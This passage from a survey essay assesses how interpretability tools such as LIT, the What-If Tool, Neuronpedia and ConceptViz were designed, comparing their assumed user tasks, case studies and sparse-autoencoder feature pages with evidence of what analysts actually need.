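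Tenney and colleagues write that "research workflows are constantly evolving". They give this as a reason for their principles, but it could also serve as a defence of the journeys. If analysts work differently every year, a fixed list of tasks will soon be out of date, and it makes more sense to build parts that people can recombine.

LIT's later history supports this up to a point. In 2020 the team demonstrated it on a sentiment classifier, a system that resolves pronouns, and a summarization model. By 2024 they were using it to improve instructions for chatbots, which few analysts would have put on a task list in 2020. J3 and J4 still describe much of that work because they are so general. Nearly everyone who studies a model looks at data, picks out examples, tries to explain an output and changes the input to see what happens. T3-Vis's question about mislabeled examples would become irrelevant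 sooner, for example in work without labels, but a designer can learn much more from it about what to build.

The project's current front page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still lists the three questions in nearly the same words, even though the models have changed quickly. (PAIR, or People + AI Research, is the Google group that develops LIT.) That pace of change is a good reason to build a flexible program, but it doesn't explain why the team left out who the analysts are or what they need to decide. Designers can also revise a published list, as the LSTMVis designers did when they added trainers to their intended users.

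### User research on the What-If Tool

In the main text of the LIT paper, Tenney and colleagues mention no interviews, observation or user study. They make claims about practitioners, for instance that practitioners often have to try many techniques, without explaining how they know. Some of these claims may come from personal experience. In the post announcing the program, Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the developers say they built on lessons from the What-If Tool. They also ask readers to suggest techniques to add, which is likely to produce a list of techniques and reveal less about what people want to find out.

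The user research on the What-If Tool was far more thorough. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes 15 months of studies, which began with a prototype for a "single user journey": editing an example and rerunning the model without writing code. The researchers recruited four teams and eight individuals at their company, all of whom were already building models. Each participant set up the prototype with their own model and data, then explored the model while thinking aloud. Participants then used the prototype in their jobs for two or three weeks, after which the researchers interviewed them. This comes close to the long-term case studies that Shneiderman and Plaisant recommend, much closer than the LSTMVis team's study of its public release did.

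After publishing the tool, Wexler and colleagues watched five novices use it on their own data at a workshop. More than 70 people attended another workshop at Harvard, where the team supplied demonstrations and suggested what to investigate. The Harvard workshop could reveal confusion about the interface, but it is weaker evidence of what people wanted to do, because the organizers had partly decided that for them.

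From these studies the team distilled five user needs, N1 to N5:

- to test many hypotheses with little code (N1)
- to understand a model through visual displays (N2)
- to try hypothetical inputs without access to the model's internals (N3)
- to examine performance on overlapping subgroups, such as women of a certain age (N4)
- to evaluate possible improvements across several models (N5)

The designers had hoped to reach journalists and activists, but using the tool required a trained model and a dataset, so the audience turned out to be more technical. They had also made the data points rearrange whenever a user moved a classification threshold. Designers usually consider it good practice to link controls and displays this tightly, but users found the constant movement confusing, so the team replaced the points with a more stable display.

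Need N3 corresponds to LIT's journey J4, N4 to J6, and N5 to J5. J3 has the weakest support. Participants in the What-If Tool studies generally disliked the idea of writing model-specific code to see a model's internals, which is one reason Wexler and colleagues treated models as black boxes. LIT's attention display and some of its salience maps need internal values, and someone has to write the code that supplies them. The LIT team had the earlier research available but don't connect any journey to it, so it is unclear whether they consulted the needs when they wrote the journeys.

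Wexler and colleagues also report three cases of other people using the What-If Tool on their own problems. In the first, a researcher wanted to know how different inputs affected a model already in use at a large technology company. The researcher loaded 2,000 examples and edited their values by hand, as in J4, then looked at plots of how the prediction changes as one input varies. For one input, the plot was flat in every example. The researcher traced this to a bug that had for some time kept the input from reaching the model.

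In the second case, as in J5, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement. One version almost always predicted higher values than the other. The code that prepared its data had swapped the first and last measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the training and test data contained the same mistake.

In the third case, MIT students trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whom to search or frisk. Apart from the date and time, many encounters differed from the most similar encounter with the opposite prediction only in the officer's identity. The students had not planned to study officers, but they concluded that the officer's identity had the most influence on their model's predictions. They then compared error rates between racial groups, which corresponds to J6.

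In two of these cases someone found a real bug, which is better evidence than an authors' demonstration. Nobody in any of the cases needed to look inside a model. The cases are therefore good evidence that people want to edit examples, compare models and measure performance on subgroups. But they involve tabular data more than text, and people were using the What-If Tool's displays, not LIT's.

### How the model determines the display

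When someone loads a model and a dataset, LIT selects which displays to show using their specifications, which give the type of every input and output. For a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the specification lists two pieces of text as inputs and a probability for each possible answer as output. The dataset's specification includes the correct answer. The metrics component identifies the class probabilities by their type and compares them with the correct answers. If the model also returns embeddings, LIT shows a map of them.

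This makes LIT easy to extend, because a developer can add a new type of output and a display for it without changing the other displays. LIT also hides panels that cannot work with the analyst's model. But which panels appear depends on what the model can supply, not on what the analyst wants to know.

For example, two people may both want to know why a classifier misreads sarcasm. One has set up her model to return only probabilities, so she can see its predictions and metrics and use LIME, which estimates the importance of words by removing some and seeing how the prediction changes. The other has set up the same model to return gradients, embeddings and attention weights too, so he gets several more displays. Conversely, two people with different goals will start from the same screen if they load the same model and data.

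The developers partly remedy this. According to PAIR's *UI Guide*, the ready-made layouts group displays into tabs by type of analysis, such as metrics or salience. Users can switch to a simpler layout, or design their own and keep only the displays they need. This leaves whoever sets up LIT for a project to fit the tool to the task. That person may know the project's goals better than the designers could, but has to do the task analysis that the designers left out.

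### Three case studies

The LIT paper includes three worked examples by its authors, each beginning with a question. In the first, they ask how well a sentiment classifier, a version of BERT, handles negation. They search a collection of film reviews for the word "not" (J1 and J2) and find 56 sentences. The metrics table (J6) shows that the classifier gets all 56 right.

They then examine one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". A salience map (J3) suggests that "not" and "ultimate" matter most. To check this, they edit the sentence (J4). Without "not", the classifier gives a strongly positive score. When they keep "not" but replace "ultimate" with "worst", the score is mildly positive, as a human reader would expect.

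The edits are better evidence than the salience map, because they show directly that both words affect the prediction. The perfect score is less conclusive than it looks, because a classifier that got one such sentence in twenty wrong would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting all 56 right, and the search leaves out sentences that express negation with "never" or "hardly". The edits covered only one of the 56 sentences. LIT's generators can apply a substitution to many sentences at once, so a wider test would have been easy to set up, although someone would have had to correct the labels of the changed sentences.

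The second case study tests whether a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to has learned gender stereotypes. Each test sentence mentions a worker, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. The study first compares two sentences side by side (J5). It then pages through the data (J1), selects occupations by the share of women in them (J2), and computes accuracy by pronoun (J6). When the pronoun refers to a worker in an occupation where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the system is right for 83 per cent of male pronouns but only 37.5 per cent of female ones.

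This is the most convincing of the three examples. Tenney and colleagues measure gender bias over a whole set of sentences, while the exBERT and BertViz papers each illustrate it with a few sentences about doctors and nurses. Each sentence in the set comes in versions that differ only in the pronoun, so the gap is hard to attribute to anything else. The example needs no explanation of how the system works inside, so it does not use J3.

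In the third case study, the researchers examine whether training data can explain an error in a generated summary. They say they loosely follow the debugging steps of Seq2Seq-Vis. They plot the quality scores of a model's summaries and choose one with a middling score (J2), which contains the garbled phrase that a cricketer "was replaces as captain by former captain". Another display shows that the model gave "by" a probability of 28.7 per cent (J3). They then retrieve the 25 training examples whose embeddings are closest to that of the example under study. The word "captain" occurs 34 times in these examples, "former" 16 times, and "replaced by" three times. They conclude that the training data gave the model a strong tendency towards the faulty phrase.

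That conclusion is too strong. A search for texts similar to one about a captain will return texts about captains, whether or not they caused the error. Counting the same words among the neighbours of a correct summary would have helped, as would retraining the model without these examples. As in Seq2Seq-Vis, similar examples are only a stand-in for the ones that influenced the model.

The search is also in an odd place. It is used to explain an error, which is J3, but it is in the tab for generating new examples and appears in the description of J4. In LIT's code, a generator is any component that takes examples and returns others, so the search counts as one. Here the journeys follow the structure of the software, even though an analyst would probably look for the search elsewhere.

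### From classifiers to prompts

PAIR's *Releases* and the project's mailing list, *lit-annoucements*, record how LIT changed. Version 0.4, in November 2021, added early support for images and tables, along with several functions from the What-If Tool, including separate classification thresholds for different groups. With version 0.5, in December 2022, the developers changed the L in the tool's name from "Language" to "Learning" because LIT now handled more than text. Version 1.0, in September 2023, let users load new models and datasets from within the interface. Version 1.1 focused on models that generate text and added a display called sequence salience.

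*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes this display as a tool for developers who use large language models. They often write long prompts, with instructions and worked examples, but see only the text that comes back. When a developer selects part of the answer, such as a sentence, the display highlights the parts of the prompt that mattered most to it in darker colours. The developer then edits the prompt and runs the model again.

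The program offers two gradient-based measures of influence. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token i by an embedding x_i. The gradient g_i measures how the probability of the selected output would respond to tiny changes in x_i. The first measure is the gradient's length, ‖g_i‖, and the second is its dot product with the embedding, g_i · x_i. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the embedding is (1, −0.5), the first measure is 5 and the second is 3 − 2 = 1. Both are quick to compute, which matters when a developer is waiting for the result, but neither shows what would happen if they deleted the word. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most such methods do not predict a model's behaviour causally, and treat the scores as hints about where to look.

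Prompts can run to thousands of tokens, so the display can add up the token scores within each word, line, sentence or paragraph. A sentence of twenty tokens that score 0.1 each then totals 2 and looks twice as important as a single word that scores 1. The team admits that long passages may look too important as a result, but reports from "anecdotal evaluation" that this is not a major problem.

The first example is a prompt for recommending dishes, with three sample recommendations. One sample includes the correct analysis that the customer dislikes onions, but its recommendation for onion soup is still "You have to try it." The model then recommends a quiche to someone who cannot eat eggs. The display highlights the analysis of the onion soup, and the developer notices that the recommendation after it is wrong.

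This is plausible, although the display highlighted the correct line and the developer found the faulty one by reading on. With only three samples, proofreading might have been as quick. The developer corrected the sample and reran the model, but the authors don't report what it produced. The developer then added an instruction to be clear about dietary restrictions, and the model answered "Not suitable for you". The prompt may have included both the correction and the new instruction by then, so it is unclear how much the instruction contributed.

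In another example, a model gets an arithmetic problem wrong, and the salience map shows influence spread evenly over earlier answers. The developer removes some distracting annotations from the prompt, and the relevant numbers become more prominent in the map, but the model still gets the wrong answer. The example is useful because it shows that a salience map can look more sensible without the model performing better.

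The origins of sequence salience are somewhat clearer than those of the original journeys. Tenney and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ashtari and others as evidence that developers usually see only a model's input and output, and that people could make sense of salience results when working on a task. They base the grouping of tokens into sentences and paragraphs on research into how people interpret information. They do not report a user study of the new display, and all the examples are their own illustrations.

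### Which journeys lasted

The "User Journeys" section of the current user guide contains two examples, the study of negation from 2020 and sequence salience, and does not include J1 to J6. The developers therefore now use the term for a worked example, which usually starts from a realistic question. The guide no longer includes the case studies on gender and summarization. PAIR's *Demos* lists no demonstration of either, and in version 1.2 the developers removed some demonstrations they considered obsolete.

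All six original journeys still have some support, as one would expect from such general descriptions. J3 has changed most. An older copy of PAIR's front page lists attention among LIT's explanation methods, but the current page omits it, and the user guide does not describe an attention display. The display may still work, but the developers have stopped promoting it. Their tutorials, listed in PAIR's *Model probing for understandable, reliable, and fair NLP*, concentrate on salience and related methods. One covers TCAV, which goes beyond J3's focus on individual examples by examining how concepts chosen by the user affect a model in general. The main addition is prompt debugging, which combines J3, J4 and J5.

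LIT can also handle more data, which mainly helps J1 and J6. In 2020 the interface could manage about 10,000 examples at once, enough for many test sets but not for most training sets. An October 2021 version of PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the same figure and said that PAIR hoped to reach 50,000 to 100,000. The current version gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the server and the user's computer. The map of embeddings may still be slow on older machines when it shows more than a few thousand points.

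It is harder to say which journeys people outside the team follow. In July 2022, two years after the release, Wexler invited LIT users to take part in a study, but none of the seven threads on the announcement list is devoted to the results. The developers ask anyone who uses LIT in their work to cite one of its papers, so counting uses by journey would mean reading each citing paper to see how it used the program. Ecosyste.ms lists 6,641 downloads of *lit-nlp* in a recent month, which may include automated installations.

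LIT is still available, but development has slowed. PAIR released version 1.3 in October 2024, with instructions for running LIT on Google's cloud service and using it with models such as Gemini and Llama. A minor update, 1.3.1, followed and is still the latest release after almost two years. A copy of the release page for v1.3 shows only six later changes to the main version of the code, although the developers do their daily work in a separate version. PAIR has formally archived some related tools, including Facets, whose displays the What-If Tool used, but it has not archived LIT. The front page still describes LIT as "under active development by a small team", the same words Tenney and colleagues used in 2020.

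## Feature browsers built by interpretability researchers, 2023–2026

LSTMVis, exBERT and the Language Interpretability Tool mostly display numbers that the model itself computes, such as hidden states, attention weights and embeddings. From 2023, many interpretability researchers turned to numbers from a second network, which they train to split the model's activity into "features" that a person might be able to name. A feature browser lets people search the features and read the texts on which each one activates. Researchers built the best-known browsers for their own work, and wrote much less than the LSTMVis team about what an analyst should be able to do.

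### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Many of a network's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses a different combination of neurons for each concept. This can work because only a few concepts matter at any one word, and the combinations seldom interfere with each other.

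A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover those combinations. It takes the vector x of neuron activity at one position, computes a score for every feature, and replaces negative scores with zero. The resulting score f_i is the activation of feature i. The network then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i. The first term penalizes error in the reconstruction, the second penalizes large or numerous activations, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

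Suppose x has two numbers, (3, 4), b is zero, and there are three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x from the first two features, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstructions are exact, but the activations add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature. If that feature activated only on Arabic text, an analyst would have a simple account of a vector that looked like a mixture of two neurons.

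Bricken's team at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features and studied a set of 4,096 most closely. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million examples and 292 hardly ever did, which left 3,636 to interpret. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, about 12 million of which were in use. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token.

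The autoencoder's features are numbered but not named, so someone has to decide what each one means. At one minute per feature, 12 million features would take a person about a hundred working years.

### The standard feature page

A browser usually gives each feature its own page. The layout comes from the interface Anthropic published in 2023, and later builders have added to it.

| Element | What it shows | Question it answers |
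|---|---|---|
| Top activating texts | Passages with the strongest activations, with the tokens shaded by strength | What does the feature respond to most strongly? |
| Activation histogram | How many tokens activate the feature at each strength | How often is it active, and how strongly? |
| Promoted output tokens | Next tokens that the feature makes more likely or less likely | How does it affect the model's prediction? |
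| Automatic description | A phrase that another language model wrote after seeing examples | What do the activating texts have in common? |
| Test box | Activations on a text that the analyst types in | Does the feature respond to this text too? |
| Steering control | The model's output when the analyst turns the feature up or down | What does the model do differently? |

One of the features in the 2023 paper responds to Arabic script. Its strongest activations are almost all on Arabic text, and the tokens it promotes are mostly Arabic characters or parts of them. The 2023 interface also underlines the words whose prediction gets better or worse when the program removes the feature. When it removes this one, the tokens that become harder to predict are Arabic.

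The list of promoted tokens worked especially well for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, because each feature in such a model adds to the scores of the output tokens almost directly. In a model with dozens of layers, later layers can amplify or cancel that contribution, so the list is only a rough guide. Templeton and colleagues relied more on steering. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering shows that a feature can change the output, but they usually had to set features outside their normal range to see interesting effects, so it is less clear what a feature does at ordinary strength.

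None of these elements shows how often the concept occurs without the feature activating. The Arabic feature, for example, does not activate on the prefix "al-" (the Arabic equivalent of "the"); a different feature activates there instead. An analyst could discover this with the test box only if she happened to try a text with that prefix.

### What the builders wrote about users and tasks

Bricken and colleagues introduce their browser by what it contains, and do not appear to state who should use it or for what. The closest thing to a task list in the paper is a set of six things that a good decomposition "would allow us to" do:

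- work out how much a feature contributes to an output
- monitor the model for a particular feature
- change the model's behaviour predictably by changing features
- show that the model has learned some property of the data
- show that it uses this property in a specific case
- design inputs that activate a given feature

These are goals for research with features. They all require first knowing what the feature means, which the browser helps people find out.

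Bricken and colleagues invite readers to repeat the team's own test of how interpretable the features are, by sorting the features at random and scoring a sample. The published browser is therefore partly a way for sceptical colleagues to check the paper. Co-author Brian Chen built it with support from another co-author, Shan Carter, and it replaced a much earlier version by Bricken. Other Anthropic employees helped explore the features at what the paper calls a "Feature Party". A record of what they looked for, and where they got stuck, would have been a useful start on a task analysis.

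Templeton and colleagues had too many features to read through, so they explained how they found the interesting ones. Usually they entered a prompt about a concept and looked at the most active features. Many of these often responded to grammar or punctuation, so they also searched for features that were active on several related prompts and inactive on unrelated ones. They looked up features whose directions were similar to that of a feature they already knew, and they ranked features by their estimated effect on the output.

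The team needed the last method because an analyst who reads only the most active features can miss the ones that matter to the answer. In one example, which the team calls somewhat cherry-picked, the prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five whose removal most weakened that answer, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by activation.

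These four methods could easily be rewritten as tasks T1 to T4, though they come only from the team's own experience.

OpenAI's tools influenced other browsers mainly because developers borrowed OpenAI's methods, data and code. Anthropic's researchers and the developers of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, both adopted an OpenAI method for generating descriptions automatically. Neuronpedia also started with OpenAI's data and code for the neurons of GPT-2. Its launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* (2024), mentions OpenAI's Transformer Debugger as an example to follow, particularly for comparing pairs of prompts and estimating which parts of a model contribute to an output. This shows which functions other developers liked, but doesn't establish which analysts OpenAI had in mind.

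Callum McDougall reproduced Anthropic's page layout in an open-source program called SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia then used to build its own pages.

Neuronpedia's developers are clearer about their users, who are researchers working with sparse autoencoders. The launch post describes engineering problems that slow these researchers down, such as producing and storing thousands of feature pages and organizing what they learn from them, but it doesn't say what the researchers are trying to find out. The developers admit that they don't know which functions would help most and that "nobody does". They planned to build quickly, collect feedback and drop what did not work. The current documentation, Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, describes the same division of labour: "Researchers do research. We accelerate them by doing everything else".

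### Do builders who use their own tool need a task analysis?

People who read feature pages every day notice what is missing and can add it without interviewing anyone. Anthropic's team replaced its first interface, and by 2024 it had also built tools for steering, comparing prompts, and finding the features active on an image. Research methods also change quickly, so a year-long user study might describe work that nobody does any more. Neuronpedia's developers, for example, expected some displays to be useful only until researchers had settled a particular hypothesis.

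This is a good argument when a team builds its own tools, but a weaker one for a public website, since most people who open a Neuronpedia page had no part in designing it. At launch, the developers referred users to Anthropic's documentation for an explanation of the page. Anthropic had published the page's layout with a paper arguing that features are easier to interpret than neurons. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses a harmless request has a different goal but sees much the same page.

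The layout can also determine what counts as understanding a feature. Bricken and colleagues scored features on a 14-point rubric. The annotator writes an interpretation and rates her confidence in it (up to 3 points), how well it fits the tokens with high activations (5) and the promoted tokens (3), and how specific it is (3). She can also give one point if the promoted tokens that do not fit have clearly smaller effects than the rest. She can do all of this from the page. She gets no points for checking whether the feature is inactive on texts where it should be active, so a feature for Arabic that missed half of all Arabic text could still score 14.

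The researchers knew about this gap. Bricken and colleagues measured how reliably a few hand-picked features responded to their concepts, and Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble doing this rigorously at scale. But someone who learns what a feature is from Neuronpedia may never come across the question of how reliably it responds to its concept.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia handled an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, in which strongly negative activations have meanings of their own. One neuron had its highest activations on the keyword "for" and its lowest on the function "sorted". Neuronpedia's usual page shows only the top activations, so the developers built a version that shows both ends. They were using the tool themselves and corrected the problem without a task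 list, but the old page was visibly wrong for this model. Builders are less likely to notice a question the page leaves out when everything on it looks sensible.

Lin and colleagues also report on Weightpedia, a site on which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim try to interpret individual weights of the same model. Their written goal is to be able to produce a short program that correctly predicts when a given weight matters. The goal is brief, but an analyst can clearly fail to reach it, even if the examples on the page look convincing.

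### Reading the top examples

In the paper that introduced the feature page, Bricken and colleagues warned against an obvious way to use it, which is to read the top examples and name whatever they have in common. They had found that many neurons seem to respond to a single thing at their strongest activations but to several unrelated things at weaker ones.

They therefore divided each unit's range of activation into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One of the authors scored 412 intervals from 162 units without knowing which units were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that he could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. This is encouraging for features, but it rests on one person's judgement. Even for features, the interpretations fitted stronger activations better than weaker ones.

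The Arabic feature shows how much a feature's strongest activations can differ from the rest. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98 per cent at high activations and 25 per cent at the lowest. The top twenty examples would be almost all Arabic, while twenty active tokens chosen at random would include about four that are not. Some of those four might be punctuation in Arabic text, which the team's test did not count as Arabic. The name still seems right, because strong activations affect the output most, but it leaves out much of what the feature responds to weakly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for transport infrastructure also responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

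A feature's top examples can be consistent even if the model has learned nothing. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word, such as "span" or "file". The top examples for such a feature would be consistent, and the feature would be easy to name. The team could make little sense of the more complex features from the shuffled model, so the control does not undermine their other findings. Still, an analyst needs evidence of what a feature does, as well as of when it is active.

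Templeton and colleagues were more careful with a feature that could naturally have been named "typo" because it activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, since it also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme and to division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. When they artificially increased its activation on a correct program, the model invented an error message. The feature's top examples include several kinds of error in several languages, but reading them could not have established that the feature does not respond to typos in English prose or that it affects what the model writes.

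### From naming features to checking names

Because there are millions of features, researchers use language models to name most of them, usually following OpenAI's method. One model reads passages marked with a feature's activations and writes a short description. A model then predicts the activations on new passages from the description alone, and the program compares these predictions with the real values. In the 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues used Claude for both steps, with 540 predictions per feature. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

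They also asked Claude to predict from a description whether the feature or neuron promotes a given token. Claude had not seen which tokens were promoted when it wrote the descriptions. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The descriptions therefore contain some information, but even for features, accuracy was only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Some of the errors may be due to Claude's guesses about the tokens rather than to the descriptions.

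Those figures are three years old, and descriptions have probably improved. Neuronpedia first generated descriptions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the site's developers called them "not currently amazing". According to its list of updates, Neuronpedia was using the latest GPT and Claude models by April 2025 and added a new method in June. But in 2026 the existing methods still failed on the Python model, producing labels like "snippets of code". The model was trained only on code, so that label was accurate but would fit nearly every neuron in it. The developers wrote a special method for Python, which gave more useful labels such as "for loop and its iterable".

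Templeton and colleagues compare automatic feature descriptions to variable names in a program, which let a reader see at a glance what something is probably for. These descriptions also change what the analyst does. In one test of which concepts had their own feature, Claude described the five most active features for each concept. A human rater, instead of naming features, decided whether any description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just about did, so the result depended partly on Claude's wording. The team found features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs this way, although the model could name them all.

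To check a feature's description, an analyst needs to look for texts that fit it but don't activate the feature, or texts that activate the feature but don't fit it. The top examples help little, because the model that wrote the description was usually given similar ones. Neuronpedia's developers added the test box because they knew that top examples can mislead. Their demonstration tests a feature that seems to be about Star Wars on a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature activates on both names. A feature about science fiction in general would have done the same, so a sentence about Star Trek would have been a better test.

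A correct name may still be too broad. One San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder corresponds to eleven more specific features in their largest. The name "San Francisco" would fit all eleven, so it would not help anyone choose between them. A name can also be too narrow when a neuron or feature has several meanings. In *Working on Neuronpedia*, an early discussion with users, the site's developer had not decided whether a neuron that responds to "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin" should have one combined explanation or two separate ones.

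Bad feature descriptions do the most damage when an analyst searches by concept. She never sees a relevant feature if its description doesn't mention the concept, so she can't correct the mistake.

### Use of Neuronpedia

When Neuronpedia started in 2023, people wrote its explanations of neurons. The developers made this a computer game with collectibles and leaderboards, in which a language model scored the players' explanations. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. He does not say how players chose their neurons, so the comparison could be skewed, but it suggests that people were about as good as GPT-4 by that measure. Lin and his colleague Joseph Bloom closed the game in early 2024 because it helped with only one part of one research question.

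The game is the best-documented use of the site because it left a record of the thousands of explanations players wrote. Lin's figures for the research platform describe its contents rather than its use. In March 2025 it held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and similar units and over 50 million explanations, about five thousand for every one the players wrote. Automatic methods had by then produced nearly all the explanations, but the figures don't measure how many people read them.

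Neuronpedia lists autoencoders from outside groups, including OpenAI, EleutherAI, Apollo Research and a team at Fudan University. Researchers can also bookmark features, comment on them and share lists of them. According to the launch post, Bloom used lists extensively in his own research.

Some people have built further tools on Neuronpedia's data. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of one in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. Like ConceptViz, an explorer with a written task list, their program starts from concepts the analyst supplies. It searches Neuronpedia for features whose descriptions resemble each concept, draws maps of the results, and links to the features' pages there. The team used it to study 26 layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features in each.

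Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the descriptions. Their program selected features by comparing the search word with the wording of the descriptions. When they searched for "fox", they consistently got features about Fox News, with "wolf" close by, and they took this as a sign that related meanings stay together across layers. But the Fox News features may have appeared simply because their descriptions contain the word "fox".

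Among the smaller tools, NP-Feature-Compare, by Melissa Wessel, shows two features side by side, such as one from a base model and one from its instruction-tuned version. LSTMVis had little support for such comparisons, and one of the user journeys in the Language Interpretability Tool was devoted to them. The existence of a separate program for this is fairly good evidence that the ordinary feature page does not meet the need. Circuit-Motifs, by Michael Kenney, looks for recurring patterns in Neuronpedia's attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's developers had added steering to these graphs by August 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

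The developers added functions for other researchers. For AxBench, a Stanford project, they made "concepts" searchable as an alternative to autoencoder features. According to the paper's full title, even simple methods outperform sparse autoencoders at steering, so the developers were willing to support work that questioned the site's main subject. They built the two-sided page and the new labels for Python with OpenAI. Since March 2025, anyone has been able to request functions publicly on GitHub.

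Most of the documented additions were for groups releasing a new method or model, who knew what they wanted to display and had a reason to ask for it. Their requests are good evidence of what people need to publish features, but weaker evidence of what people need to use them. Someone using the site to explain a model's strange answer has no release to prompt a request, and the developers will probably never hear whether the attempt succeeded.

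## Feature explorers designed from a task list, 2025–2026

A feature page is useful once an analyst knows which feature to look at, but often she starts with a concept, such as superheroes, and wants to find the features that represent it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) present a program to do this in *ConceptViz*. They tested it on sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, each with an autoencoder of 16,384 features, or about 426,000 features in all. The analyst has to choose a layer, find promising features in it, and check that they respond to her concept rather than to something similar.

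Li and colleagues call these stages identification, interpretation and validation, and assign two tasks to each:

| Stage | What the analyst must be able to do | View in ConceptViz | Counterpart on a standard feature page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | T1: word a concept query and improve it | Concept Query | None |
| Identification | T2: choose the autoencoder that best captures the concept | SAE Discovery | None |
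| Interpretation | T3: see how all the features are distributed across concepts | Feature Explorer | None |
| Interpretation | T4: compare a feature's description with its activations | Feature Details | Example texts, histogram, promoted tokens |
| Validation | T5: test a feature on her own text | Input Activation | Test box |
| Validation | T6: change a feature's strength and observe the output | Output Steering | Steering control |

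T1 to T3 have no counterpart on a feature page because the analyst does them before choosing a feature. Neuronpedia partly supports these tasks elsewhere on its site. Its search finds features whose descriptions resemble a query or that activate on a text the user supplies. It also has a map of features, but *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) finds the map too cluttered for making discoveries. ConceptViz also helps the user word the query and ranks the layers.

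### Tasks from the literature and from other tools

The intended users are experts on language models who want to explore concepts with sparse autoencoders. Li and colleagues derived the tasks from an "extensive literature review" and a close look at two existing tools, Neuronpedia and the code library SAELens. They don't report asking any of the intended users what they do, and they don't say how many papers they read or how they got from the papers to the tasks.

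They nonetheless state confidently that these users "struggle with formulating effective queries" for words with several meanings, such as "interest", and have to search dozens of autoencoders by trial and error. To support the claim that concept queries are vague, they cite PromptMagician, a tool for people who write prompts for image generators. For the claim about trial and error, they cite papers on autoencoders and how their features differ between layers. These papers can show that many autoencoders are available, but are unlikely to show how analysts choose among them.

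The bibliography also contains two careless errors. The entry for exBERT cites an unrelated paper of the same name, about adding specialist vocabulary to a model, and the entry for Neuronpedia lists the wrong authors. These errors are small, but they matter more when designers consult no users and depend heavily on their reading.

In ConceptViz, the analyst starts by searching the feature descriptions. She can look up which features respond to a word only at T5, after she has selected a feature to test. Templeton and colleagues, whose paper the ConceptViz team cites, usually started from the features active on a prompt. T5 and T6 also match functions that Neuronpedia offers, so the team may have taken them from that tool rather than from an account of how people work.

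### Searching the descriptions

For T1 and T2, the program compares the query with GPT-4o mini's descriptions of all the features by converting each text into a vector and measuring cosine similarity. It then ranks the layers by how many of the 10 best matches they contain, does the same for the best 100 and the best 1,000, and averages each layer's three ranks.

This ranking measures how many descriptions resemble the query, which is not quite the same as how well a layer represents the concept. An autoencoder that splits plants into twenty narrow features will probably rank higher than one with a single good plant feature, though the single feature might be easier to study.

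The map for T3 also consists of descriptions. It places similar ones close together, marks the query with a red pin, and divides the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters depending on how far the analyst zooms in.

The view for T4 offers more than a standard page does. The program ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they resemble its description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. A text that activates the feature strongly but doesn't resemble the description suggests that the description leaves something out, while one that resembles the description but barely activates the feature suggests that the description is too broad. These texts give an analyst the counterexamples she needs to check a name, so she doesn't have to think them up herself.

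### Finding a feature for "plant"

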